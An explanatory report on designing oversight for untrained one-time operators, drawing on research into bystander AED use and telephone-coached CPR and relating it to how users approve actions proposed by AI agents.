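# Designing AI oversight for untrained, stressed, one-time operators

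## What an untrained operator can be asked to do

Many automated systems depend for their safety on people who have never used them before. The best-known example is the automated external defibrillator (AED), a device kept on the walls of stations, offices and gyms. When someone collapses, a bystander opens the AED and follows its instructions to stick two pads on the person's chest. The device makes the diagnosis by reading the heart's electrical activity through the pads and working out whether a shock could help. If so, it signals the bystander to press a button, as *Radiated radiofrequency immunity testing of automated external defibrillators*, an engineering study, describes.

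The stranger is a one-time operator, a person who has to work or supervise a system once, without training or practice on it. Time is usually short. In a cardiac arrest, for example, the brain can suffer irreversible damage within five minutes. The operator usually does not know where the system tends to fail, and so cannot tell an ordinary instruction from a mistaken one. Often the operator also has no alternative to obeying, since a bystander who distrusts the AED cannot read a heart rhythm either. Researchers can reproduce the lack of training without the danger. *Minimal instructions improve the performance of laypersons* (Beckers, Fries and colleagues, 2005) tested medical students with AEDs in a mock cardiac arrest during their first week of study, before they had received any instruction.

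People now face a milder version of the same problem at home with AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions for a user, such as sending, buying or deleting. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the user often states a goal in ordinary language, and the agent plans the steps and carries them out with software tools such as a web browser, under much less human supervision than earlier systems had. Before some actions, many agents show an approval prompt, a request to allow or deny that action. Someone who uses an agent every week may still be a novice at the decision on the screen, such as whether a folder with an unfamiliar name can be deleted.

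### Seven tasks under one word

The word "oversight" covers at least seven tasks, and they make very different demands on a beginner.

| Task | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Sets the system going | A passenger presses the button that makes an aircraft land itself after the pilot passes out |
| Carry out a physical step | Does what the machine has no hands for | A bystander sticks the AED's pads on a bare chest |
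| Confirm | Gives a go-ahead that the system waits for | The bystander presses the shock button when the AED signals |
| Judge | Decides whether the machine is right | A parent decides whether a chatbot is right that a child's fever can wait until morning |
| Monitor | Watches over time for signs of trouble | A user follows an agent through an hour of online shopping |
| Stop | Halts the system | A shopper hits the emergency button when a child's shoe catches in an escalator |
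| Repair | Undoes damage or gets the system working again | A user restores files that an agent deleted by mistake |

Confirming and judging are easy to confuse because both can end in the same click. Nobody expects a bystander who presses a defibrillator's shock button to have checked the heart rhythm. A user who clicks "allow" on an agent's prompt makes much the same movement, but that click protects the user only if some judgement came before it. Anyone can press a stop button, but knowing when to press it requires understanding the system, unless the danger is in plain view, as when a shoe is caught in an escalator.

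*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) observes that proposals for human oversight of AI typically don't specify what the overseer should do. At a 2025 seminar documented in *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg listed what the term can include: approving outputs, monitoring a process with a chance to intervene, correcting results, pressing a stop button, and re-examining a decision after someone contests it. A law or product description that promises "human oversight" might mean any of these tasks.

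*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) calls the terminology "vexingly ambiguous" and proposes to sort it by cause and effect. If the system needs a person's approval, nothing happens until that person acts. If the person has only a veto, the process continues unless they intervene. The difference is large for a one-time operator because it determines what the system does if the user doesn't respond, even though an older scale of automation levels makes it look small by placing the two arrangements next to each other. A semi-automatic AED delivers no shock if the bystander freezes and doesn't press the button. A fully automatic AED gives a warning and then shocks by itself.

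By the stricter definitions, a one-time operator is not an overseer. Gaube and colleagues require that an organisation designate overseers, train them and embed them in its structures. Baum and Laux require systematic preparation, and they add that clicking "approve" on every decision does not make someone an overseer. Langer and colleagues note that the EU AI Act places no duty of oversight on private end-users. In practice, companies still rely on such people. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the burden of overseeing agents falls almost entirely on users, who must pursue their own goal and monitor the system at the same time, and who stop paying close attention after enough approval prompts (approval fatigue).

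### Why people follow the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking and thinking for oneself. The hiring study *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the standard definition, by Mosier and colleagues, which covers two kinds of error. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm, and a commission error when they follow a machine's wrong instruction.

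Training seems to weaken the bias, although the evidence is less clear-cut than the headline figures suggest. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 people from nine countries who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy's. In most rounds they then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the rounds where participants could check the picture themselves, cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group.

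The two groups differed in skill as well as in their training with AI. The public had scored 52% in the practice rounds, close to chance, against 77% for the cadets, and a person who is guessing loses little by taking advice. Members of the public also changed their answers about as often for a human analyst (11.1%) as for an algorithm (12.1%). Part of the gap may therefore come from skill at recognising aircraft rather than attitudes to machines. The concern still applies to one-time operators, because they lack skill at the task too.

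Wrong advice from a machine can mislead experts too. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions had all been correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the rest. A bystander with an AED has no such record to go on and follows the device because nothing better is available.

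A person is usually right to follow the machine if it is better at the task than they are. Automation bias causes harm when the designer has relied on that person to catch the machine's errors.

### Cranor's framework

A designer can look for such misplaced reliance before the system reaches anyone, using the method in *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (Cranor, 2008). Lorrie Cranor, a computer security researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, was dealing with people who ignore browser warnings and choose weak passwords. She starts from the premise that non-experts rarely take a security measure unless a message prompts them, such as a warning, a status icon, a policy or a training course. The analyst follows that message to the person who receives it and looks for places where it could fail.

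The person must first notice the message and pay attention long enough to take it in. Noise, competing tasks and habit can all prevent this. In an eye-tracking study that Cranor cites, most users did not even look for the padlock icon that marked a secure website. Next the person must understand the message, including what to do about it. A warning that describes a hazard without giving instructions leaves many people unsure how to respond. The person must then believe the message. People consider whether it is accurate, whether the recommended action would work, whether they could carry it out, and how long it would interrupt what they were doing.

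People must also be able to do what the message requires. Cranor added capability to an older model from research on warnings because people are sometimes blamed for failing at tasks they could not do. Her example is a password policy that requires users to memorise random-looking strings. When people finally act, they can still press the wrong button, leave out a step, or finish with no way to tell whether it worked.

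On the station platform, a bystander might miss a spoken instruction in the noise, fail to understand where the second pad goes, or understand everything but hold back for fear of hurting the man. Each failure needs a different remedy, since louder speech won't reduce fear. If the instruction arrives at the moment of need, a one-time operator doesn't have to remember it from a course or recognise unaided that it applies, which makes one part of the framework easier. Cranor presents the framework as a checklist with deliberately loose links between its parts, and she left testing its usefulness to later work. Designers can use it to identify where people might fail, but only experiments can measure how often they do.

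Her first advice is to take people out of the loop where possible. The designer lists every point at which the system relies on a person, tries to automate each one, and only then works on helping people with what remains. Early anti-virus programs asked the user what to do about every virus they detected, while later ones repaired or quarantined the file by default. If people still fail too often, the designer reconsiders automation that had seemed too imperfect, because it may still do better than they do.

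Cranor's other two strategies are to make the task easy and to teach people how to do it. A one-time operator can't be taught in advance, so the case for automation is stronger here than in the offices she was writing about, where an employer can run a training course.

However, some things can come only from the person. Cranor names physical manipulation and knowledge of context. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) argues that AI agents also depend on the user's knowledge of context. Whether it is safe to delete all the temporary files in a folder depends on how the user works, and the user's instructions to the agent may not cover that. If they don't, a better model cannot make up for the missing information. Wang and colleagues also examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that all kept the user involved in security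 decisions, 15 of them through approval during the task.

Wang and colleagues argue well for consulting users about their own wishes. The product count is weaker support, because the popularity of approval prompts among companies is poor evidence that users catch bad actions. Wang and colleagues also describe users who turn into "OK-button machines". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action an agent takes, and recommends human decisions at defined points, which depend on how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. These criteria don't cover whether the person deciding can tell a good action from a bad one, which is no easier when the action is risky.

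### Four conditions, and the one a novice lacks

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and sets four conditions for the operator. The first is causal power, a real ability to change what the system does or what follows from it. A broken stop button gives only what the paper calls a pseudo-option. The second is epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to recognise the risk and knowing an action that would reduce it. The third is self-control, the capacity to decide on an action and follow through with it. The fourth is fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone's interests. Each condition comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

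A bystander in an emergency usually has fitting intentions but limited causal power. With a semi-automatic AED, the bystander can give or withhold a shock that the device has recommended, but can do little else to affect its decision. The bystander's self-control is uncertain. Sterz and colleagues say that exhaustion and inattention undermine self-control, but they count even a reflexive slap on a stop button, milliseconds before a factory robot would injure a worker, as a self-controlled act, so haste alone does not disqualify an operator.

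The bystander lacks epistemic access, and time pressure and automation bias reduce it further. Of the sixteen helping and hindering factors that Sterz and colleagues list, only training affects all four conditions, and a one-time operator by definition has no training. On their account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible, so a bystander who could not have known that an instruction was wrong is not to blame for following it.

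However, the condition requires only enough knowledge for the task. A bystander needs to know very little to press an AED's flashing button when a voice says to, but would need a medical education to overrule its reading of the heart. A designer can therefore meet the condition by informing the person better or by choosing a smaller task.

The user of an AI agent knows which photographs matter and whether the hotel should be in Lisbon or Porto, often better than any software could, but may have no idea what a line of code in an approval prompt will do to the disk. A prompt that shows the photographs to be deleted lets the user apply what they know. Most consumers cannot make the necessary judgement if the prompt shows only the code, even though both prompts can have the same "allow" button.

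## Public defibrillators: the machine decides and the bystander acts

An AED makes the diagnosis itself, so its user only has to do some physical tasks and watch for a few things. *European Resuscitation Council Guidelines 2025 Adult Basic Life Support* (Smyth, van Goor and colleagues, 2025) sets out a sequence in which the device and the user take turns.

| Step | What the bystander does | Who decides |
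|---|---|---|
| Start | Sees that someone is unresponsive and breathing abnormally, and fetches the AED | The bystander, often with help from an emergency call-taker |
| Switch on | Opens the lid or presses the power button | The bystander |
| Bare the chest | Opens, moves or removes clothing | The bystander |
| Place the pads | Sticks two pads to the skin | Drawings show where; the bystander matches them to the body |
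| Stand clear | Lets go of the patient and keeps others away | The AED sets the moment; the bystander checks that nobody is touching |
| Analyse the heart rhythm | Waits | The AED |
| Shock | Presses the button (semi-automatic) or stays clear (fully automatic) | The AED decides whether; on a semi-automatic model the bystander controls when |
| Resume chest compressions | Pushes on the chest until the next analysis | The AED sets the timing |

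The machine checks for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart muscle quivers instead of pumping, and for a very fast rhythm that leaves the patient without a pulse. If it finds neither, the bystander cannot make it deliver a shock. But the bystander can prevent a shock the patient needs by failing to press the button, pulling off the pads or switching the machine off.

Delay is therefore the main danger. Smyth and colleagues report that, for patients whose heart rhythm a shock can treat, each minute of delay is associated with a 3–6% lower probability of surviving to leave hospital. Older guidelines, which Beckers and colleagues quoted in 2005, put the loss at 10% a minute.

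The hardest judgement left to the bystander is recognising a cardiac arrest before opening the AED. The patient gasps in 30–60% of cardiac arrests, and people often mistake the gasping for a sign of life. The European guidelines therefore advise anyone in doubt to assume a cardiac arrest and begin cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), meaning chest compressions with or without rescue breaths, because compressions rarely do serious harm to a person whose heart is still beating. The AED adds a second layer of protection, since it does not recommend a shock for a normal rhythm.

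Some models leave one more decision to the user, who must select a special setting for small children. Hansen, Løfgren and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of different methods to activate the pediatric mode*, gave each of 90 laypeople one of three such devices. Selecting the setting meant changing the pads, using a key or pressing a button, depending on the device.

### Novices with a manikin

Most of the evidence on complete beginners comes from simulations. A volunteer enters a room where a manikin lies near an AED, often a training version that gives the usual prompts but delivers no current. The researchers measure the time to the first shock and check where the volunteer placed the pads.

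In an early test in 1999, Gundry and colleagues compared 15 sixth-graders with 22 professionals. Beckers and colleagues report that every child put the pads in the right area, but the children had received brief instruction beforehand, so they were a little better prepared than a passer-by would be.

Beckers and colleagues gave half of their 236 new medical students a semi-automatic AED and half a fully automatic one, without explaining either. Of these students, 226 (95.8%) delivered a shock, in 81 seconds on average and 178 at most. The pads were in the right place in 85.6% of cases. Twenty-eight students had earlier training as nurses, paramedics or emergency technicians, and they were ten seconds faster than the rest. They don't account for the high success rate, because even if all 28 delivered a shock, so did 95% of the others.

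A week later the same students tried again, after a 15-minute general lecture on defibrillation that did not cover the particular device. The average time fell to 57 seconds and correct pad placement rose to 92.8%. The slowest student took 95 seconds and three never delivered a shock, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that everyone could now deliver one within a minute. The study also cannot separate the effect of the lecture from the effect of having used the device once.

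Even in the first test, the students had an advantage over a real bystander. The researchers read each of them a short text explaining that the patient was unconscious and not breathing and that the device in front of them might help. The students didn't have to recognise a cardiac arrest, find an AED or decide whether it was all right to use it, so the 95.8% measures only what people do after those steps.

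How well untrained bystanders use a defibrillator can depend on the model. In *Automated external defibrillator use by untrained bystanders* (2004), 64 novices each used one of four models, with 16 people per model. With two models, every pad ended up on the manikin's skin, but with the other two, 50% and 44% of the pads did not. Some volunteers stuck pads over the clothing, and others never opened the packet or peeled off the lining.

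Some volunteers put the pads on bare skin but in the wrong place. With one of the two models whose pads always went onto bare skin, the pads were far enough out of position in 56% of uses to threaten the effect of the shock, the worst result of the four models. All four still delivered a shock within three and a half minutes, and no volunteer had significant contact with the manikin at that moment. The number of shocks delivered to a manikin therefore probably overstates how many patients would have received a useful one.

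*Effects of AED device features on performance by untrained laypersons* (2009) linked such differences to particular features. The researchers randomly assigned 120 volunteers to six models and gave them no instructions. A shock was delivered by 109 (91%), at a median of 79 seconds. Eight of the 11 who failed never switched the device on. The median time to switch it on was 12 seconds for models started by opening a lid, 17 for those with a pull handle and 37 for those with a power button. People open the lid anyway, so a device that switches on when they do removes a step that a novice can miss.

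Users also did better when the prompts were more detailed. When the voice described in detail where the pads go, 38 of 39 users (97%) placed them adequately, compared with 50 of 73 (68%) when the instructions were less detailed. After the shock, 84% of users began CPR when the device talked them through it step by step, compared with 51% when it only told them to start.

These comparisons can't isolate the effect of prompts, because the models differ in many ways at once. The 39 users with detailed pad instructions must have come from about two of the six models, and clearer drawings or better pads on those models could have contributed to their results. Still, given the size of the gaps, prompts probably played a large part.

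The volunteers hardly noticed the differences. On a scale from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very difficult), their average ratings for the six models ranged only from 1.28 to 1.71. A manufacturer that relied on users' ratings of ease would have learned almost nothing about which design worked.

Clothing can delay a shock, and a voice prompt may not solve this. In *Effect of patient clothing removal with scissors on time to defibrillation*, Omatsu, Matsuyama and colleagues (2026) tested 40 Japanese students from health and welfare courses on a manikin dressed in a T-shirt and a buttoned shirt. Half had to cut the clothes with trauma scissors, which many AED kits include to help rescuers, and the other half worked without scissors. The median time from power-on to shock was 118 seconds with scissors and 91.5 without. Omatsu and colleagues estimate the difference at 24 seconds, which by the European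 figures would lower the chance of survival by 1–2%.

Pad placement was poor with or without scissors. Only 10% of the students placed the front pad correctly and 55% placed the side pad correctly, although 34 of the 40 had attended a basic course at some point. These figures are much lower than the 85.6% Beckers and colleagues reported in Aachen, but the two teams scored placement differently. Beckers and colleagues passed a pad if it covered at least half of a target area, whereas Omatsu and colleagues failed any pad with an edge over one of three boundary lines, such as the middle of the chest.

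Neither score shows how many patients would die because of a misplaced pad. Smyth and colleagues find too little evidence to recommend one pad position over another, and advise rescuers to follow the manufacturer's drawings. They say the pads must be on bare skin. A pad stuck to a shirt or still in its wrapper is therefore a clear failure, but the harm from a pad a few centimetres out of place is uncertain.

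### Errors in real cardiac arrests

Volunteers in simulations feel little of the fear that a real cardiac arrest causes, and nobody dies if they hesitate. AEDs used in real emergencies record each heart rhythm they analyse and what followed, so researchers can later work out where an attempt went wrong. *Automated external defibrillator and operator performance in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Zijlstra, Bekkers and colleagues, 2017) examined 1,114 such recordings from 2012 to 2014, containing 3,310 rhythm analyses.

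The machine recognised 99% of cases of clear ventricular fibrillation and 98% of the rhythms that needed no shock. Of its 1,091 recommendations to shock, 44 (4%) were wrong, and only two of the resulting shocks changed the patient's rhythm. Of its 2,219 recommendations not to shock, 26 (1%) were wrong.

In 59 cases (5%) the AED recommended a shock and the patient did not get one. The operator failed to deliver it 33 times, removed the AED 17 times and pressed the "off" button eight times, which leaves one case unaccounted for. The counts do not include reasons. In some of the 33 cases the operator may have frozen or missed the prompt, and in others the operator may have seen somebody touching the patient and waited too long.

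Operators also caused errors that at first look like device errors. Of the 44 times a device wrongly recommended a shock, Zijlstra and colleagues attributed 28 to the operator and 15 to the device. Smyth and colleagues, drawing on the same study, cite continuing CPR during the rhythm analysis as a typical operator error. Chest compressions can distort the signal and lead the device to a wrong decision, so a bystander can affect a medical decision they aren't meant to influence. The instruction to stand clear therefore protects the analysis as well as the people nearby.

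The recordings probably come from a mixture of passers-by and people with some preparation. *The contribution of lay rescuers in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Zijlstra, 2018) describes a Dutch system that texts trained volunteers to take AEDs to patients, and reports that AED use almost tripled after the system began. A group made up entirely of one-time operators might do worse.

An older study from Boston also suggests that the most likely error is a missed shock. *Performance and error analysis of automated external defibrillator use* (2001) covers 3,448 rhythms from 1995 to 1997, in which the reviewers found 132 errors. In 130 of them, a patient who needed a shock did not receive one, and in the other two, a patient received a shock they should not have had. The reviewers attributed 70 of the errors to operators and 55 to the machine. The city's emergency medical services took part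 in the review, and the operators were probably ambulance crews or other professionals, which suggests that even experienced operators make these errors.

### Does the shock button help?

The two types of AED differ in what they do if the user doesn't respond. Because missed shocks far outnumber wrong ones, Zijlstra and colleagues suggest that fully automatic AEDs could prevent most errors.

The paper's own counts support a narrower claim. Operators failed to deliver 33 of the 59 missing shocks, and a machine that shocks by itself would probably have delivered most of those 33. It might also have helped some of the eight people who pressed "off", if they were looking for the shock button. It would not have kept the AED attached in the 17 cases where someone removed it, or stopped anyone from doing CPR during the analysis. The 33 shocks are about a quarter of the 129 errors, counting both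 wrong recommendations and missing shocks.

Automation can also confuse users. In the second test by Beckers and colleagues, the fully automatic model's voice prompts confused three students, who tried to press a shock button and turned the device off. All three had used the same type of device a week earlier. People apparently expect an important action to need a button, so a device without one has to make clear that they don't need to do anything.

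The students were also slightly faster with the button. In the first test, they delivered a shock after 77.5 seconds on the semi-automatic model and 85.2 seconds on the automatic one. The automatic model waits three seconds longer by design, which explains less than half of the 7.7-second gap.

For a rough comparison of this delay with the missed shocks, suppose that automation makes every shock 7.7 seconds later but delivers the 3% that operators now miss (33 of 1,091), and that the chance of survival falls steadily with time. The two effects are equal if a missed shock delays treatment by a little over four minutes (7.7 seconds divided by 0.03). If the operator corrects the mistake at the next analysis, the delay may well be shorter than that, which would make the button the better choice. If the patient then has to wait for the ambulance, automation is likely to be better.

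The calculation combines data from students in a classroom exercise with data from operators in real emergencies, so it can show only that the two effects are of similar size. Sources disagree even about which type of defibrillator delivers the shock sooner. Smyth and colleagues cite two studies for their statement that, in simulations, fully automatic models shortened the time to the shock, reduced errors and increased safety. *A study comparing the usability of fully automatic versus semi-automatic defibrillation* (Monsieurs, Vogels and colleagues, 2005), one of the two, tested untrained nursing students.

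Hosmans, Maquoi and colleagues (2008), in *Safety of fully automatic external defibrillation*, randomly gave 176 untrained laypeople a fully automatic or semi-automatic AED in a scene that included a second bystander. Rescuer and bystander were both safe in 34% of cases with the fully automatic model (23 of 68) and 18% with the semi-automatic one (15 of 82). This counts against the usual safety argument for the button on semi-automatic models, which is that the AED cannot detect who is leaning over the patient, while a person who controls the timing can look round first.

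Hosmans and colleagues offer two explanations. The fully automatic model gave additional instructions, and rescuers with a button to press interacted less with the other person. Because the models differed in their prompts as well as the button, a semi-automatic AED with better warnings might do as well. The result still weakens the assumption that a person who controls the timing of the shock will use that control to protect others. In Aachen, more than nine in ten students delivered the shock safely with either type, but each was alone with the manikin and only had to keep their own hands away.

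Accidental shocks seem to be rare. *Is external defibrillation an electric threat for bystanders?* (2009) found 29 adverse events in a search of the medical literature. Many minor shocks will go unreported, so published cases are a poor measure of frequency, but Smyth and colleagues also judge the risk to rescuers to be low. The patient faces near-certain death without treatment, so a small risk to people nearby is a weak reason to let a shock depend on a frightened stranger.

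The 2025 European guidelines report simulations that favour fully automatic AEDs, but recommend AEDs in general without preferring a type. Resuscitation Council UK's *Adult basic life support guidelines* (2025) likewise explain how to use both fully automatic and semi-automatic models. This caution is reasonable while the evidence consists mostly of manikin studies. That evidence slightly favours full automation, provided that the prompts make clear that the user doesn't need to press a button to deliver the shock. None of it suggests that requiring a button press works as a check on the machine's diagnosis.

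### Most bystanders never start

All these errors are few compared with the cardiac arrests in which no bystander uses an AED. In Japan, which has invested heavily in public defibrillators, bystanders witnessed 28,354 cardiac arrests with a cardiac cause in 2023. They gave CPR in 59.7% of them and a shock from an AED in 1,407, or 5% (Takaishi, Kono and colleagues, 2026, *Psychological barriers to bystander AED use*). For England in 2024, *Bystanders' attitudes towards drone delivered Automated External Defibrillators for out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Bernstein, Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports AED use in 11.9% of bystander-witnessed arrests and CPR in 76.8%.

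The two rates are not quite comparable, because the Japanese one counts shocks and so leaves out every case in which a bystander attached an AED but it found no rhythm to shock. Neither rate measures unwillingness to use an AED, because often there was none within reach. *Barriers and enablers to public access defibrillation* (Thies, Metelmann and colleagues, 2026), which gathered the views of 46 experts from 14 countries, points out that most cardiac arrests happen in residential areas, where AEDs are scarce. Many existing devices are behind locked doors outside business hours.

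In Japan, 54.2% of patients who received a shock from a bystander were alive a month later. Worldwide, fewer than 10% of people survive 30 days after a cardiac arrest outside hospital. The gap overstates the AED's effect, because patients who receive a shock already had a treatable rhythm and someone nearby who acted quickly. Even after a generous allowance for those advantages, the unused devices represent a large loss of life.

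An AED delivered to a cardiac arrest often goes unused. Bernstein and colleagues describe a Swedish trial in which drones flew to 72 cardiac arrests over 13 months. The drone arrived before the ambulance in 37 cases, but people attached the AED to the patient in only six. Two patients received a shock, and one of them survived. In Denmark, drones delivered an AED in all 16 eligible cases, but nobody attached one, largely because the ambulance came quickly.

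To find the point at which people hold back, Takaishi and colleagues asked 1,050 Japanese adults, excluding health professionals and station staff, to imagine being alone on a station platform when a stranger collapses. Of these, 72.6% were highly willing to run up to the person or call for help, but 40.6% were highly willing to fetch an AED and 25.7% to use one. An imagined scene cannot show what these people would do in a real emergency, but the pattern is striking because 60.5% of them had attended AED training.

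The answers also varied with temperament. Takaishi and colleagues measured personal distress, the tendency to feel overwhelmed by another person's suffering. With other factors held equal, each additional point on a five-point scale was associated with 36% lower odds of being willing to use an AED. The link with running up or calling for help was weaker and could have been due to chance. Distress seems to deter people from using the AED in particular, although the manikin studies suggest that nine in ten could deliver the shock once they had the device.

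This reluctance extends beyond Japan. Harvard Health's *Let's put the "public" in public defibrillation* describes an older survey at Amsterdam's central station in which more than half of 1,000 adults said they would not use a nearby defibrillator.

Bernstein and colleagues interviewed 14 people who had been present at a real cardiac arrest, and they gave more concrete reasons. Most had been unsure how to use an AED, and some did not know where to find one. One man knew a device was nearby but did not let others bring it, because he feared something might go wrong and wanted a medical professional to take over. Several would not have left the patient alone to fetch an AED. "What if the moment I leave, this person dies", one asked. Most said they would go if someone else could stay.

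Other people sometimes made things harder. A nurse who asked for an AED had to argue with security guards, who demanded identification and disputed that the patient had been in cardiac arrest. A woman whose uncle had collapsed said she felt "stretched thin" trying to follow instructions and carry them out at the same time. For someone in her position, an AED's voice prompts and a call-taker's instructions can compete for attention, though many of the interviewees most wanted live coaching by phone.

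Everyone in this group had given CPR, so the interviews leave out bystanders who froze or walked away. Most of the 14 lacked confidence in CPR too but did it anyway, which shows that doubt need not stop a person from acting. An AED adds obstacles, since someone has to find it, fetch it and believe that an ordinary person is allowed to use it.

The experts assembled by Thies and colleagues name similar barriers, and the paper's review of earlier work lists fear of doing harm, uncertainty about the law and the belief that the device is complicated. That belief is largely mistaken, and the fear of harm is exaggerated because the machine recommends a shock only when it detects a treatable rhythm. But a bystander who has never opened an AED has no way to know this.

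Women in cardiac arrest are less likely than men to receive CPR or a shock. Smyth and colleagues suggest that rescuers may be afraid of exposing a woman's chest or of being accused of sexual assault. Their guidelines tell rescuers to put treatment before modesty. The rescuer can leave a bra on if the pads fit on bare skin around it, and should move it if they don't. An AED voice prompt explaining this would spare the rescuer from having to decide during the emergency.

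Whoever installs an AED can remove some of the obstacles to using it. Smyth and colleagues recommend unlocked cabinets because reported theft, loss and vandalism affect fewer than 2% of AEDs, and because locks and similar measures slowed people down in two simulations. In one survey of first responders, breaking the glass caused half of the injuries people suffered while getting at an AED. European and British guidelines recommend signs stating that anyone can use the device without training. Many people do not understand the current signs, and researchers have yet to show that better ones lead more bystanders to open the cabinet.

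## Emergency calls and apps: coaching a stranger through CPR

A bystander with no AED within reach usually has a phone. In telephone CPR, an emergency call-taker can work out whether the patient is in cardiac arrest, then talk the caller through chest compressions until an ambulance arrives. This divides the work much as an AED does.

The caller is a stranger to the call-handler but usually knows the patient. *What factors delay initiation of bystander CPR in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest?* analysed 200 recorded calls to the British emergency number, and only 17 callers did not know the patient. Spouses made up the largest group. CPR began in 188 of the calls (94%), and the caller started it in 141 of those. The researchers had replaced any call in which the call-handler failed to identify the cardiac arrest or the caller was not with the patient, so the 94% describes what coaching achieves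 once the call-handler knows what is wrong and has someone beside the patient.

### Two questions, then one step at a time

CPR should start if the patient is unconscious and not breathing normally, so the dispatcher needs to find out both. A draft of the European guidelines, ERC (2025), tells bystanders to phone as soon as they find someone unconscious, before they check the breathing, because the dispatcher can help with that check. An untrained bystander then doesn't have to make this difficult judgement alone.

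The breathing question is the harder of the two because of gasping, which *'She's sort of breathing'*, by Riou, Ball and colleagues, describes as a continuing barrier to recognising cardiac arrest. *Swedish dispatchers' compliance with the American Heart Association performance goals* examined 936 cardiac arrest calls, of which dispatchers recognised 79%. In the 115 missed arrests it details, breathing came up in 95% of the calls and consciousness in 92%, so most were missed because the caller's answer misled the dispatcher, not because the dispatcher forgot to ask.

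The order of the questions matters too. *Changes to DA-CPR instructions* (Painter, Chavez and colleagues, 2014) compared a conventional American script with a simplified one. In the conventional script, the dispatcher asked for the patient's age and sex and the caller's phone number and name before asking whether the patient was conscious and breathing. The simplified script moved those two medical questions up and left the patient's sex and the caller's name and number until CPR was under way.

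It then gave instructions in the order the caller would need them: get the patient on their back on the floor, kneel beside them, put one hand on the middle of the chest and the other on top, then push down with straight arms while counting aloud to ten, repeatedly. The call-taker can't see anything, but can hear from the counting whether the pace is right. Even so, call-takers often depend on what callers tell them. In 87 of the 188 British calls in which CPR took place, the evidence for it was the caller's confirmation.

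### How hard to push

American guidelines from 2015 recommend compressions 5 to 6 centimetres deep, at 100 to 120 a minute. Untrained people tend to push too lightly, and researchers have tested whether wording the instructions differently would help.

In *Instructions to "push as hard as you can"* (2008), Mirza and colleagues combined two trials with 332 records of people doing CPR on a manikin under a dispatcher's instructions. One script said to push down firmly 2 inches (5 cm), and the other said to push as hard as you can. Average compression depth was 29.7 mm with the first script and 36.4 mm with the second. Compression speed hardly differed, and neither group had trouble letting the chest rise again between compressions. The scripts also differed in smaller ways, so this phrase may not explain the whole difference in depth.

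A British trial by Trethewey and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of wording. *Interventions to optimize dispatcher-assisted CPR instructions* (Dainty, Debaty and colleagues, 2024), a review of 31 studies, reports the trial's results for 330 people. Average compression depth was 35.4 mm among those told to push "approximately 5 cm", 40.9 mm among those told "at least 5 cm", and 46.8 mm among those told "hard and fast", with no target depth.

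A likely reason is that a person kneeling over a patient cannot easily measure five centimetres but can feel how hard they are pushing. Painter and colleagues also mention fear of causing harm, and a frightened person can take a word like "approximately" as permission to stop early.

Even with the best wording, many people missed the target depth. Depths in the "hard and fast" group had a standard deviation of 15 mm. If the depths followed a bell curve, nearly 60% of people would have pushed less than 5 cm and almost 20% more than 6 cm.

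*'Push as Hard as You Can' Instruction for Telephone Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (Novosad, Roth and colleagues, 2014), a small trial, found no benefit. Thirteen people per group did compressions for ten minutes, and the average depth was 46.1 mm with the instruction "as hard as you can" and 44.1 mm with "5 cm". With so few people, the true gain could still be as large as the one Mirza and colleagues found. The advice also depends on help coming soon, as one participant who had been told to push as hard as possible dropped out exhausted after seven minutes.

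Pushing harder may also make it more difficult to release the chest fully. In a trial on a child-sized manikin, reported by Chen, Ko and colleagues (2019) in *Interventions to improve the quality of bystander cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, 53% of those told to push as hard as they could released it fully, compared with 75% of those told how deep to push. *Potential to enhance telephone cardiopulmonary resuscitation with improved instructions* shows a similar gap with its own reworded script (61% against 80%), although that difference could be due to chance.

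Evidence from real emergencies is thinner. When dispatchers in Singapore replaced "push 100 times a minute 5 cm deep" with "push hard and fast", the average time from the call to the first compression fell from 239 to 219 seconds, according to Dainty and colleagues. Other things may have changed between the two periods. The calls still support the idea that a short phrase gets people moving sooner, since callers began about 28 seconds after hearing the simplified instruction, compared with 37 seconds for the standard one.

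### Short scripts and misplaced hands

In a trial by Dias and colleagues, summarised by Chen and colleagues, a simplified script cut the time to first compression from 79 to 61 seconds and increased compression depth from 29.7 to 35.6 mm. But correct hand position fell from 84% to 35%.

Painter and colleagues found the same trade-off in a study of 75 people with an average age of 61. People given the simplified script started after 99 seconds instead of 123 and pushed about 7 mm deeper, but their hands were in the correct position for 63% of compressions, compared with 86% under the conventional script. The simplified script had dropped the words "right between the nipples", so people had to judge for themselves where "the middle of the chest" was.

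Much of the 24-second saving probably came from asking fewer questions first, as Painter and colleagues acknowledge. Their participants also knew from the start that the patient was unconscious and not breathing. A real caller has to find that out, so the saving on a real call could be larger or smaller.

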